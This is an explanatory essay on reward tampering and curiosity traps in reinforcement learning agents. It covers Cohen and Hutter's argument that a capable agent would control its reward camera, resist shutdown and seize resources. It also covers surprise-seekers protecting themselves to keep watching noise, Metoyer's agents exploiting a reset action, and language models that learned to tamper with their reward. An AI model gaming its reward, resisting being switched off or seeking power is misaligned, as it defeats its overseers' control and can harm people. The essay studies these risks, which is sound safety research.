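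In their 2022 paper on how advanced agents intervene in the provision of reward, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would do more than hide. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box with a screen that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

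The agent has to learn where its reward comes from, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward could equal the number on the screen (the "distal" explanation) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" one). The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then gets a reward of 1 whatever the screen shows, which rules out the distal explanation. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

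The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent:

- It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the answer is worth the cost.
- It does not start out considering the distal explanation far more plausible than the proximal one.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.
- Its possible actions include some plan that would secure its reward against all opposition.
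- It can beat less capable opponents at any contest that can be won.

Even after defeating all opposition, an agent that plans for the long term could still make its reward more secure. Cohen gives the example of a defence against comets, which the agent would build even if it only reduced the risk of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. The agent would use all the energy it could get for such purposes, including energy that people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

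Cohen accepts that the argument doesn't apply to some agents. An agent that counts only its next five rewards has too little time to experiment, so the fourth assumption fails. The third assumption fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves planet Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. Cohen also doubts that the argument works for agents of moderate ability. People would switch off an agent that tampered openly, so an agent that could not defeat them would do better not to tamper.

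His interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't just edit the place in its memory where the reward is stored, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it might, but people would then shut it down, so the edit would gain it little unless it also protected itself. The interviewers also raised Turner's claim that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. Cohen replied that an agent that has to do well in one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it can interfere with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that work out their goals as they go, but it doesn't apply to agents that act from habit, as the agents in Burda and colleagues' maze probably did.

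### Limits on reward and limits on harm

A limit on a fixated agent's reward, whether per step or in total, does not limit the harm the agent can do. The claim that its harm is limited is easy to confuse with claims about its reward.

Suppose there are N possible observations and the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities P match the true ones. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

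average surprisal = Σ P(y) log₂ (1/P(y)) ≤ log₂ Σ P(y) × (1/P(y)) = log₂ N

The two sides are equal when all observations are equally likely, as they are with static. The screen with 256 images is therefore already at its limit of 8 bits per look.

The limit does not hold for a predictor that is wrong about the probabilities. A predictor that expects heads 90 per cent of the time earns an average of 1.74 bits per toss from a fair coin, above the limit of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Surprisal has no maximum, so the reward can keep rising as the predictor becomes more confident in its mistakes.

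Squared error is easier to limit. If the program restricts every forecast to a number between 0 and 1, the error on 200 black or white pixels can't exceed 200 per frame. Static already gives 50, so an agent that installed a predictor that was always completely wrong could only quadruple its reward. Without the restriction, or if the agent can remove it, a predictor that forecasts 1,000 for every pixel gives about 200 million per frame.

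The total reward from static has no limit, because the agent earns another 8 bits each time it looks. Discounting makes the total finite, but it still grows with the agent's horizon, from 800 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 to 8,000 with 0.999.

The total information an agent can gain, by contrast, is limited. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, base an agent called Inq on this fact. Inq normally pursues its task reward, but at each step it may follow an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps chosen to teach it as much as possible. The probability that Inq follows an expedition rises with the information it expects to gain, up to a cap.

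Suppose Inq's belief in the true hypothesis ν goes from w₀(ν) to w₁(ν), w₂(ν) and so on, up to wₙ(ν). The logarithms of the successive changes add up to

log (w₁/w₀) + log (w₂/w₁) + … + log (wₙ/wₙ₋₁) = log (wₙ/w₀) ≤ log (1/w₀)

because no belief can exceed 1. Averaged over the hypotheses the agent started with, the right-hand side is the entropy of its initial beliefs. An agent that starts with 16 equally likely worlds can therefore expect at most 4 bits of information in its whole existence. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero.

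Neither limit on reward limits the harm an agent can do. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can receive at most 1 per step, yet it still behaves like a survival agent. A limit per step can even leave self-protection as the only thing worth doing. Cohen's agent already receives the maximum reward and can gain only by making that reward more secure, so it builds a comet defence.

### A surprise-seeker with endless noise

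Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent does not turn into a survival agent. Their example is the surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each surprise. To be equivalent to a survival agent, it would have to be surprised at every step when its code is intact and at no other step. They assume that an agent whose code has changed receives only predictable input, so it is never surprised. But an agent with intact code is not surprised at every step, because intelligence does not guarantee a constant supply of surprises.

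An endless source of noise provides that supply. Ring and Orseau do not consider this case, so the conclusion that follows is an inference from their argument and not one of their results. If the agent's utility is surprisal, a television with 256 equally likely images gives it the maximum of 8 bits per look on average. The value of watching the television is then

8 × Σ γᵗ × P(agent and television both still work at step t)

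The agent cannot raise the 8, so it can increase the total only by keeping itself and the television working for longer. A surprise-seeker that plans far ahead would therefore behave much like a survival agent that also looks after a television.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody switches the agent off for good, and a separate 1 per cent chance that the television breaks for good. The agent can remove either risk, the first by protecting itself and the second by protecting the television.

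| What the agent protects | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 269 | 15.7 |
| Itself | 402 | 15.8 |
| Itself and the television | 800 | 16.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, protecting both nearly triples the value. The agent would give up as many as 36 steps of watching to set up the protection, even while both risks continued. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not give up a single step.

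A surprise-seeking agent would probably have more reason to resist being switched off than to resist losing its television. Randomness is easy to find, so an agent that loses one screen can look for another or toss a coin, but the agent itself is harder to replace.

A curious agent could also learn what its reward depends on more easily than Cohen's agent could. Its distal explanation is that reward comes from learning about the world, and its proximal explanation is that reward comes from any mismatch between its forecast and the image it receives. Cohen's agent has to tamper with its camera to tell its two explanations apart, whereas a curious agent only has to watch static for a while, because the reward continues after the learning has stopped.

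Watching a screen that fills its view would stop the agent from seeing threats. Ring and Orseau describe a similar dilemma for the prediction-seeking agent, which must gather information to stay alive but makes prediction errors whenever it does. The surprise-seeker loses less reward when it looks around the room, only the difference between the 8 bits from the screen and whatever surprisal the room provides.

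Ring and Orseau say that the knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it has to exist to go on learning. But if its goal is information gain, this reason weakens as the agent learns. An agent that can expect 4 bits in total has little reason to protect itself once it has most of them. Static, by contrast, would always give a surprise-seeker a reason to survive.

An agent that has not tampered with anything can have the same reason to resist people as one that has. The motive comes from planning far ahead with a reward that continues only while the agent runs. Cohen accepts something close to this in the Hear This Idea interview, where he says that an agent convinced of the distal explanation might still seek power to keep the number on the screen high. If the danger of wireheading lies in this motive, a sufficiently capable agent fixated on a television could be just as dangerous.

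### What keeps the experimental agents harmless

An agent needs certain abilities before it can act on such a motive. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists some that would lead an agent to resist its off-switch. The agent has to understand that it runs on a machine people can turn off, and that being turned off would make it less likely to reach its goals. It also has to choose actions by working backwards from those goals.

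The agents in the television experiments lacked these abilities. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent made no plans, none of its actions affected the computer it ran on, and nothing it observed indicated that somebody could switch it off.

Researchers have kept agents that do plan in small worlds. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq on grids of at most 400 squares, with agents that looked six steps ahead. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value. A threat that far in the future would hardly affect what the agent does now.

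These limits come from the agents and their worlds. The agents tested so far have been harmless, but that is little evidence of what a better planner would do with the same reward formula and the same television.

### A capped reward and a reset action

The agents in Metoyer's experiments tampered with their reward process, but they were as harmless as an agent watching a television. Metoyer wanted to know whether limiting the total intrinsic reward protects that reward from exploitation. Some researchers have proposed limited rewards as a safer target for AI systems because they give a system less reason to act in extreme ways.

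His agents have three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time until the agent relieves it. The agent's "drive" D is the sum of the three squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in drive, and over an episode of T steps these rewards add up to

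(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

The agent also earns a task reward of up to almost 1, with more for finishing sooner. The reset action sets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75 at once, but using it again earns only as much as the needs have grown since the last reset.

An agent that does not complete the task can therefore never earn more than 0.75, however often it tampers. It could earn more by resetting its needs once or twice and then completing the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks, and every layout had a solution worth more than 0.75.

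The trained agents did not find these solutions. In the first task, with the key, the door and the goal, the reset action cut successful training runs from 71 of 80 to 2. Agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum intrinsic reward. In the second task, where the agent unlocks a door and picks up a ball, the reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

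The intrinsic reward helped until the agents could produce it themselves. In one version of the first task, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded when the intrinsic reward was added. When the agents were also given the reset action, 1 of 20 succeeded.

The penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action restored success in all 20 runs, which surprised Metoyer, who had predicted about 3 successes. The typical episode shrank from 635 steps to 35 because the agents now went to the goal. Even this small penalty outweighed the benefit of tampering, since the best policy in a simplified version of the task gained only about 0.012 from it.

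The objective did not require abandoning the task, so the failure lay in how the agents learned. Metoyer suggests an explanation he has not tested. An agent that chooses at random among its seven actions would use the reset action about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would probably keep its needs low and earn it most of the available intrinsic reward. These frequent small rewards could then influence its learning more than the rare reward for reaching the goal.

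The experiment shows that a limit on total reward does not guarantee that an agent will do its task. It is weaker evidence about noisy televisions, because Metoyer did not test prediction error, which can give unlimited total reward. If an agent has no task reward, staying at a television may be its best available policy, and better learning would then only make it more likely to stay.

A small penalty would also be less effective on the television. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, the television is worth 30 and the corridor about 1.98. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the television would still be worth 20. The penalty would have to exceed 0.28 per step, almost the whole reward of 0.3, for the corridor to become the better choice.

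Metoyer's agents are also evidence against the claim that tampering is what makes an agent dangerous. They interfered with the input to their reward function and did nothing worse than wander for 600 steps. They did not defend the reset action, although nothing in their world threatened it. For agents this simple, tampering harms the designer about as much as watching television does, because both result in a failed training run.

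### The danger of exploring

Agents that never get stuck can also do harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. In any world a computer program could describe, including worlds with random events, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. They prove that in a world that meets one condition, every event either eventually happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. This applies to the agent's own destruction, and the same reasoning would apply to an accident that injures a person.

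The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has climbed along a dangerous ledge ten times. There is a possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which the eleventh climb would bring the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent must eventually climb again. If each climb has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n climbs is at most

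(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 climbs is about 0.7 per cent. The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without that opportunity "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

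The condition on the world, called "No Heaven", rules out any course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. Watching endless static seems to be such a course of action for a surprise-seeker, though Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this case. They do say that an agent could stop exploring, in effect freezing its policy, if it recognised that its designers would always give it nearly maximal reward. An agent that settles at a television does much the same, and so avoids the ledge. It may be useless, but in a dangerous world it can be safer than an agent that keeps exploring.

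Preventing an agent from fixating on a television can therefore expose it to other dangers. Inq explores for information gain, so static would not hold its attention for long, but the theorem still covers it. The danger comes from the guarantee, however, not from information gain itself. AIXI, which has no such guarantee, may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk and stop.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. It defers to the mentor less often over time, and they prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor has to be trustworthy, since it takes the risks of exploring.

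In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make this design more cautious. Their agent considers the most probable models of the world that together cover a set share of its beliefs, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause an event. The method takes too much computing power to use directly.

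A pessimistic surprise-seeker could still get stuck at a television, because its caution about unfamiliar actions wouldn't stop it from watching a screen it has watched before. But blocking its own off-switch would be unfamiliar, so the same caution should make it unlikely to do that. A designer could therefore limit the harm from a fixated agent without curing the fixation.

### Whether the habit could spread

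A trap might also do harm by changing how an agent behaves elsewhere. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models that learn to exploit flaws in their rewards can go on to misbehave more widely. According to Metoyer, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained in environments they could exploit sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

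The curious agents in mazes and video games have little opportunity to do anything similar. An agent that has learned to press a remote control might carry the habit over to similar situations, pressing other buttons that produce noise or settling more quickly at the next television. But it has learned nothing about people, rules or cheating, so it has no broader idea of misconduct to apply elsewhere.

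A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about curiosity traps, wireheading and reward tampering. If its designer gave it a bonus for surprising results, it might learn to collect the bonus by producing random text, even when instructed to look for something useful. To the model, this could resemble the exploits that led other models to misbehave more widely. None of the television experiments tested whether collecting a bonus this way leads to wider misbehavior.

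Metoyer raises a similar possibility for language models, which he also labels as speculation. Some training methods score each answer relative to other answers to the same question. If part of the score came from a signal the model could supply itself, that signal might crowd out a rare reward for doing the task, as the reset action may have done for his agents. The model would then fail at its task, but that alone would not make it behave badly elsewhere.
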